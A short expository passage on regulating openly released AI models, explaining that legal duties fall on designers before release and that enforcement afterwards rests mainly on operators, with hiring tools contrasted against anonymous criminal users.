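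Designers can't enforce a lock on an AI model after releasing its weights, so lawmakers can only give them duties to carry out before the release, such as documenting the intended purpose and testing for foreseeable misuse. After the release, lawmakers have to rely mainly on operators to keep the model within its limits. Regulators can inspect and fine a known company that uses such a model to rank job applicants, but it is harder to enforce the law against an anonymous criminal because they would first have to find that person.
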